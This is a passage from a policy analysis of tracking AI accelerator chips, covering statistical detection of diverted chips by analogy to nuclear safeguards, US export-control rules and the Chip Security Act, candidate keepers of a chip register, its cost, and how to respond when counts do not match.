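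A diverter can also spread the losses by taking 100 chips from each of the 100 areas. This would yield 10,000 chips but change each area's discrepancy by only 3 percent of its normal error. Even a test on the world total would raise an alarm only about 9 percent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, work out the best way for a thief to spread thefts over several periods, and the same mathematics applies to thefts spread across areas. If the errors are independent, the thief should take material from each account in proportion to the square of its error, σ. For example, if σ is 1,000 chips in one country and 2,000 in another, the thief should take four times as many chips from the second. Improving the least accurate accounts therefore makes more difference than improving the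 most accurate ones.

Taking 100 chips from each of 100 areas would require 100 dishonest owners or resellers, any of whom might reveal the scheme. The known smuggling cases were much more concentrated, and Company-1 alone bought about 80,000 chips. Keeping a separate account for each large buyer would suit that pattern well. A government cheating on a treaty can coordinate thefts more easily, but mostly within its own borders, so its national balance is the most important one to check.

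Real areas would also hold very unequal numbers of chips. If 72 percent of the world's stock is in the United States, as the customs-based estimate suggests, the American balance would cover about 14.5 million H100-equivalents. Detecting a loss of 10,000 would require a σ of about 0.02 percent, which is hardly easier to achieve than the σ needed for the world as a whole. A country with that many chips would need separate accounts for each owner or site.

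This arithmetic fails if the areas share an error. Burr and colleagues distinguish random errors, which tend to cancel, from systematic ones, which don't. In one illustration they assume a random error of 1 percent and a systematic error of 0.5 percent. If all 100 areas overestimated their book stock by 0.5 percent, perhaps because they all used the same wrong yield, each would appear to be missing about 1,000 chips, well within its normal error of 3,040. But the apparent shortage worldwide would be 101,000 chips, enough to look like a very large secret project.

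Inspectors can correct for a constant bias if they have a period when they know nobody took anything. *Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses* suggests creating such a period through heavier surveillance before the main accounts begin. For chips, this might mean watching a packaging plant around the clock for three months to learn how far its records normally differ from its real output. The surveillance has to be good enough to rule out theft, because if someone was already taking 200 packages a month, inspectors would mistake the thefts for bias and subtract them from every later balance.

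### Slow losses and late discoveries

A thief can also spread losses over time. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, and the two require different tests.

Suppose someone takes 1,000 chips a month, and the error in each monthly balance has a standard deviation (σ) of 1,000 chips. Inspectors who want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the year have to set the monthly limit at about 2.6σ. That gives them only a 5 percent chance of noticing the theft each month, or about 47 percent over the year. If they instead test one balance for the whole year, the loss is 12,000 chips and the standard deviation is √12 × 1,000, or about 3,460, so their chance of noticing rises to 97 percent.

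Avenhaus and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the inspector doesn't know how the thief will spread the losses over time, testing the overall balance gives the highest detection rate that the inspector can guarantee. Another advantage is that errors in counts made during the year cancel in the yearly balance. If inspectors count 500 chips too many at the end of June, June's discrepancy comes out 500 too low and July's 500 too high, because the same count closes June and opens July.

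The drawback of the yearly test is delay. If the thief had taken all 12,000 chips in January, the monthly test would almost certainly have revealed the theft at the end of that month, 11 months before the yearly test. Avenhaus and colleagues found no test that was best in all circumstances. They also warn against running every test at once, because the false alarms would get out of control.

A cumulative balance may reveal losses that are too small to detect in a yearly one. The total loss from a steady theft grows in proportion to the number of years, but random error grows only with the square root of that number. If 1,500 chips disappear every year and the yearly random error is 1,000, then after five years the loss is 7,500 and the error about 2,240, so a test at that point would have a 96 percent chance of detecting the loss. A constant bias also grows in proportion to the number of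 years, so adding more years does not help distinguish it from theft.

Investigators don't have to wait five years for a pattern to emerge if the register tracks chips by serial number. The register can keep every missing chip on an open list, even after inspectors have reset the book stock to what they found. If 1,500 chips go missing every year, the list will have 3,000 entries after two years, and investigators can check whether the same companies keep appearing on it.

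The acceptable delay in detecting a diversion depends on what the thief can do in the meantime. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months, and it plans inspections accordingly. A diverted server has to be shipped and installed first, which may take several months. After that, 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. A yearly balance would come too late to prevent a forbidden training run, and the 90-day updates that Scher and colleagues propose might too. Earlier warning would have to come from location checks and tips.

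Late discovery is less of a problem for export controls. Accelerators last for years, so finding a smuggling network after a year can still stop future shipments, although it won't recover earlier ones.

Even frequent records are useful only if somebody looks at them. Lyman describes a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, where fuel solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium escaped from a pipe. Officials had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational there. Yet the plant's accountants noticed nothing odd until eight months after the leak began, and confirming the leak took another month.

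### The cost of false alarms

Inspectors could detect smaller losses if they accepted more false alarms, and Lyman argues that they should. The IAEA's advisers settled on a false-alarm rate of 5 percent in the 1970s. Lyman thinks that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, people would accept a higher rate, just as they accept stricter searches at airports.

However, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would lower the smallest detectable loss by only about a quarter, from 3.29σ to about 2.49σ. With 100 areas, inspectors would have 20 false alarms to investigate in each round instead of five. They might come to expect an innocent explanation every time and dismiss a real diversion as a clerical error.

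Investigating a discrepancy can also be expensive. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it seemed to be powder stuck inside the equipment, but the IAEA could not rule out a diversion without cutting the equipment open, which the operator resisted. After the dispute became public, the operator spent $100 million to remove, clean and replace equipment. It took more than two years to bring the unexplained amount below 10 kilograms.

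Checking on missing chips should cost much less than checking on missing plutonium, which can stick to the inside of pipes. An inspector can send the owner a list of missing serial numbers and ask to see some of the chips within 48 hours. An honest owner loses a few hours of staff time, and many of the errors will turn out to be typing mistakes. For a first inquiry like this, Lyman's argument for accepting more false alarms is stronger for chips than for plutonium.

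The case for acting on a small discrepancy is weaker when the consequences are serious. Cutting off a cloud company's chip supply for three months over a misplaced shipping file could ruin the company. Between governments, a false accusation of secret AI training might wreck the agreement the accounts were meant to protect. Under a sensible system, inspectors would therefore ask about small discrepancies, but penalties would follow only when they had identified particular chips and a named holder, and the explanation they were given had failed.

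### What to do about 1,500 missing chips

In the invented country, inspectors started with a discrepancy of 12,000 chips and explained all but 1,500. Assuming each chip is as powerful as an H100, the right response to the remaining 1,500 depends on the quantity of concern.

If the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, the country fails. The missing chips would be enough for more than 90 clusters of that size, and no statistical argument can make them acceptable. The inspector would have to pursue each chip until someone produced it or proved it was destroyed. Paperwork errors will always leave a few of the 1,400,000 chips unaccounted for, so no large country could pass this test completely. A threshold of 16 makes sense for deciding which clusters owners must declare, but not for judging a national balance.

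If the quantity of concern is 10,000 chips, the 1,500 still unexplained are well below the limit, but the inspector can't close the case yet. The 10,500 explained chips exceed the quantity of concern, so the finding depends on whether the explanations are true. The inspector should first check the 7,000 chips reported to be in transit, which would be easier to trace if every transfer required 14 days' notice, as Scher and colleagues propose.

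A Japanese case shows why inspectors need to check explanations for a shortfall. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over its lifetime than it should have received. A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms by attributing 106 to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to discarded fuel casings. Each explanation was plausible, but Lyman doubted that anyone could measure the amounts in the waste so precisely. Chip inspectors should be able to check explanations more reliably, because they can ask to see the chips in question.

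If the explanations hold up, the inspector can accept the balance, keep the 1,500 serial numbers on the open list, and look for links between them. The chip model also matters, because if the missing chips were B200s, 1,500 of them would equal 3,750 H100-equivalents, and three years of similar losses would exceed the quantity of concern.

At 100,000, even the original 12,000 would not be alarming. The inspector can close the balance and pass the list of missing chips to the police, who may still find an ordinary smuggler. The rest of the inspection budget would be better spent looking for chips that were never recorded.

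## Who would keep the register, under what law and at what cost

Investigators can pursue missing serial numbers only if someone has the power to collect serial numbers, and no government can demand them for all accelerators. The United States comes closest because its export rules can still apply to an advanced chip after it leaves the country, but its officials learn most about a chip when it crosses the border and much less afterward.

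### What American officials can demand now

BIS, the American export-control bureau, receives export filings and license applications, and exporters must keep their records for five years. Some foreign data centers keep inventory logs for BIS, and foundries report to it on part of their output. BIS can also ask for a vendor's sales records during an investigation, as the Commerce Department did when it asked Nvidia about Megaspeed.

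BIS receives no routine reports of who owns a chip after its first foreign sale, or of chip sales between American companies. If a reseller in Malaysia sells 300 accelerators to a neighboring company, no general rule requires the reseller to send BIS the serial numbers.

The five-year limit also affects the opening stock. Nvidia launched the H100 in March 2023, so sellers could start discarding the records of the first exports in 2028. A government that wants a register should ask sellers before then to keep them.

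Grunewald and Fist explain that better data are hard to get because companies have an incentive to know as little as possible. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a diversion, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations if they failed to investigate strong warning signs and a violation followed.

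BIS could investigate more itself, but in mid-2025 it had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. A year earlier, it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China.

Outside researchers have been able to trace smuggled chips to Russia by examining parts from Russian weapons that Ukrainian soldiers recovered. No one recovers servers from Chinese data centers for them to examine.

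### A duty to report transfers

Grunewald and Fist's proposed notification duty would fill part of this gap. Under their draft regulation, whoever owned the chips before a transfer would have to email BIS a spreadsheet of serial numbers by the end of the following month. Transfers would include moves between two buildings of the same company and sales that left the chips where they were. Grunewald and Fist modeled the text on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras and think BIS could adopt it without new powers or a larger budget.

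A smuggler would not file an honest report, but the supplier probably would, and the supplier would list the smuggler's company as the last known holder. If that company then moved the chips without reporting the move, it would break the rules even if nobody could prove that the chips had reached China.

The duty to report applies above a threshold of 100 "items" in export category 4A090, which covers computers, while the chips themselves fall under 3A090. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, a reseller could move 800 accelerators every three months without reporting them. Counting the accelerators inside each server would fix this.

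The draft also covers only changes, so a chip that never moves would not enter the database. It applies only when a foreign place or company is involved, so the North Carolina supplier would not have had to report its sale to Hao Global. The first report would have had to come from Hao Global itself.

### Paying informants

Because honest reporting has these limits, Grunewald and Fist would also reward people who report violations. A Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would copy the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. By mid-2025 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. At the same rates, a tip that led to a penalty the size of Seagate's $300 million would earn the informant $30 million to $90 million.

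They also recommend letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Such suits produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered in fiscal 2022 under a similar law on fraud against the government. Foreigners should be eligible for both kinds of reward, since most violations probably happen abroad.

Rewards for informants seem well suited to chip smuggling because the schemes need many people to repack servers, print labels and drive trucks. An anonymous tip started the Singapore case. But the rewards come out of penalties, and a shell company without money can't pay a penalty. Informants would therefore gain the most from reporting large sellers that can pay.

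### The January 2026 rule

Legal chip sales to China create another opportunity to count chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licenses for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The exporter must show that American customers will not face delays and that the chips are not for military use. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and the buyer's procedures for screening remote users.

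Total exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that customers in the United States have received for use there. For example, if Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could export up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The exporter supplies these figures, but BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications.

Smuggling could inflate this limit on exports to China, because a chip sold in the United States and then secretly exported would still look like an American sale. Hao Global agreed to buy 3,160 H200s. If a vendor had delivered them all and booked them as American sales, it could have legally exported half as many, another 1,580, to China. To apply the limit properly, BIS would need to know whether the chips counted as American sales were still in the country.

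The most useful condition for chip accounting is that a laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in the deal must test every shipment before export. The favorable license policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips assembled in Asia must enter the United States first. Every H200 licensed under the policy therefore passes through a small number of places where someone could read its identifier.

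The rule doesn't require anyone to record every chip's identifier. The laboratory checks that the chips perform as described, and it may test a representative sample, such as 200 chips from a shipment of 20,000, without examining the rest. BIS could ask the laboratory to scan every identifier, which would be cheap because the shipment has to stop there anyway. Inspectors could later check chips in China against the resulting list, if they ever got access.

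BIS expected the new policy to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. In the same notice, BIS estimated that an ordinary application takes about 30 minutes. Neither figure is a believable estimate of the time needed to document supply, security and remote users.

There is little public evidence on how well the rule has worked. Officials have still not disclosed how many H200s Chinese companies bought, so outsiders cannot check the 50 percent limit. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the United States was still allowing H200 sales case by case in December 2026.

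A worldwide licensing rule could have given BIS similar information about exports to many more countries, but the government withdrew a draft of such a rule in March 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a law that would let the Commerce Department create something close to a register. The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on every controlled chip before export. Later versions are more flexible and slower. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding another version to the annual defense bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

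| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What counts as a check | Location verification | One of several methods, including audits and location pings | Audits, company attestations, location pings or another reliable method |
| Reports to BIS | License holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The rule must require reports of failed checks | The rule may require reports of failed checks |
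| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The reporting duty became weaker in June, when its wording changed from "must" to "may". Without a reporting requirement, a company that learned 500 chips had failed their location checks would have no duty under the new rule to tell BIS.

The optional record matters even more for accounting. The June text would let the department demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. In principle, this would cover the Malaysian reseller and its neighbor. But it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up, so the record could not support a worldwide balance.

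Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, since reconstructing records later is much harder than keeping them. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, because periodic audits would give owners time to move chips. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring audits at short notice.

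The House committee approved its version by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last major obstacle by backing the addition of the chip bills to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The final text was released on December 8 and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Its details may differ from the June amendment.

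The act was not yet law as of December 9, but Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If it becomes law in December with the June deadlines, the first compulsory checks could come as late as December 2027.

The defense bill includes two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would simplify enforcement, because a Blackwell chip that arrived in China during the ban would be evidence of a violation even if no one traced its serial number. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chip-making equipment to China, which could limit the number of chips made outside any American register.

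### Four possible keepers

BIS is only one possible keeper. The others differ mainly in whose records they could get.

| Keeper | Who would trust it | What it could see | What it could compel | Chips made in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors such as Nvidia | Many customers, and governments to a lesser extent | Their own sales, and chips running their software | Contract terms, backed by refusal to sell | Only Huawei and other Chinese vendors could record them |
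| BIS | The United States and probably its allies | Export filings, and later transfers if the law required reports | Records, fines and licenses, but very little inside China | Almost none |
| A group of chip-producing states | Its members | Foundry, packaging and memory records in those states | Whatever each member's law allows | None unless China joined |
| An international body that includes China | Potentially both sides, if both took part in inspections | Whatever the agreement opened to it | Inspections that members had accepted in advance | Yes, if China opened its factories |

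Vendors have the best records and could start soonest. But a vendor that finds a diversion may lose a large customer, so it has a reason not to look closely. Each vendor also sees only its own chips, so it could miss a buyer who used one data center to justify orders with several vendors.

BIS has no such commercial conflict, and it can fine people. It is probably the best choice for catching smugglers, since they don't need to trust it, but it would be a poor keeper of the register for an agreement with China. Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It is therefore unlikely to accept a count made under that law, or to open SMIC's records to an agency that exists partly to keep chips out of China.

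A group of producing states could see much more of the supply chain. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States are home to TSMC and the three main memory makers, so together they could compare the number of dies with the number of memory stacks. Each would need a law requiring its companies to share the data, but they could keep a shared register without agreeing on every export restriction. They would still know very little about Huawei.

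Only a body that included China could count both countries' chips. Shavit's consortium and the organization in Baker's hypothetical treaty are examples. Such a body would take years to set up and would have only the powers its members gave it.

The practical course is to have vendors and BIS keep the register at first, but design the records so that others can check them later. Vendors could keep the detailed lists, report transfers to BIS in a common format and publish a cryptographic commitment to each list. If an international body took over in 2030, it could at least confirm that nobody had altered the lists since 2027.

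### What it would cost

No government has published a budget for a chip register, but a rough estimate is possible for chips outside the United States and China. These chips account for about 18 percent of total computing power, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If they were spread across 200 sites and inspectors checked 300 chips at each site once a year, that would be 60,000 checks a year.

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks a year, this would take 60 inspectors, ten times the number of officers BIS had in the region. But Shavit's checks also cover tampering and activity logs. If reading identifiers took two inspectors a week per site, including travel, the work would take 400 person-weeks, or about nine full-time inspectors. The table uses an assumed cost of $300,000 a year per inspector, including travel and support.

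| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors (9 or 60) | $2.7 million | $18 million |
| Servers for location checks | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Database and analysts | $25 million | $25 million |
| Total | $30.2 million | $55.5 million |

The server costs come from the IAPS estimate for a worldwide network. The $25 million is what a CSIS report recommended for modernizing BIS's technology, including data and analysts, according to Grunewald and Fist. That $25 million makes up most of the low estimate, and treating it as a yearly cost of the register is a guess.

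At the high end, the register would cost about as much as BIS's enforcement budget, which was roughly $55 million in mid-2025, but only about $15 per H100-equivalent, for chips that sell for more than $20,000. The number of sites is the weakest assumption. With 2,000 small sites instead of 200, the cost of inspectors would rise to between $27 million and $180 million.

In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties covering 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. That means a penalty of about $58,000 per chip, roughly twice the price. The calculation also assumes that BIS can collect the money, which is possible when the violator is a server maker but not when it is a shell company that has dissolved.

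These figures leave out the companies' own costs. Large sellers probably already track serial numbers and could automate their reports. Companies that have never kept an inventory of individual chips would have more work, especially in the first year.

### Objections from industry and buyers

The industry's trade groups call the tracking technology untested. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the groups want proof at worldwide scale before any mandate, which nobody can get without deploying the technology widely. That is a good reply, but a trial with a few thousand exported servers could still come first. The June amendment also weakens the trade groups' objection by accepting audits in place of location pings.

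CSIS warns that poorly calibrated rules could erode the trust that helps American chips sell. It also notes that a draft of the bill did not say what would happen if users faked their location signals. The June amendment includes a clause meant to reassure buyers, which says that nothing in the amendment directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. This is weaker than a ban on kill switches, which would reassure foreign buyers more.

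The amendment offers concessions to companies worried about lost sales. It asks the department to recommend looser export rules for chips with security features, and it allows waivers if the requirements place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Grunewald and Fist add that American demand was strong enough in 2025 for Nvidia to sell chips at home instead of to risky buyers abroad. This argument holds only while demand stays that strong, and American demand doesn't help a Malaysian cloud company that loses its place in the queue.

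Both the June text and the CNAS proposal leave out most small buyers, the June text because it covers only data-center chips and the CNAS proposal because it sets a threshold. A university with two servers would not have to file reports under the CNAS proposal. But with this exemption, Chinese universities that buy a few smuggled chips at a time might also go unnoticed.

The risk of exposing trade secrets is a stronger objection. The register could leak even if its keeper released only totals and answered narrow queries, so the keeper should have to pay for strong security from the start.

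### When the numbers do not match

A register also needs rules for owners who can neither produce their chips nor document their destruction. The seller or BIS can start by holding the next shipment. Suppose a cloud company has registered 2,000 accelerators, cannot produce 150 of them and has ordered another 1,000. Holding the order would delay an honest company but give it a strong reason to search its warehouses, and it would limit how many more chips a dishonest company could divert. This would have been a useful response to Company-1, which kept ordering for two years, but not to a shell company that planned to disappear after one purchase.

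An inspection comes next. If the license already gives BIS a right of entry, a refusal would be a violation in itself.

A fine requires evidence that someone broke a rule, though not always that they meant to. One advantage of the CNAS proposal is that a missing chip, though weak evidence of smuggling, would be much better evidence that its owner had failed to report a transfer.

Refusing a license or putting a company on the Entity List requires less proof, as the Megaspeed listing showed. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed about two years after opening its investigation. With a list of the missing chips, officials could have made smaller demands much sooner.

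BIS can do little in China, so it has fewer choices for H200s licensed to buyers there. It could still refuse the next license until the buyer shows that the earlier chips are where they should be.

An international body could ask for an inspection and report a refusal to its members, but it could not fine a government. Its members would decide whether to stop exporting chips to the country concerned. The threat of losing imports would do little to deter a country that made its own accelerators, so an agreement would have to specify in advance how members would respond if such a country refused an inspection.
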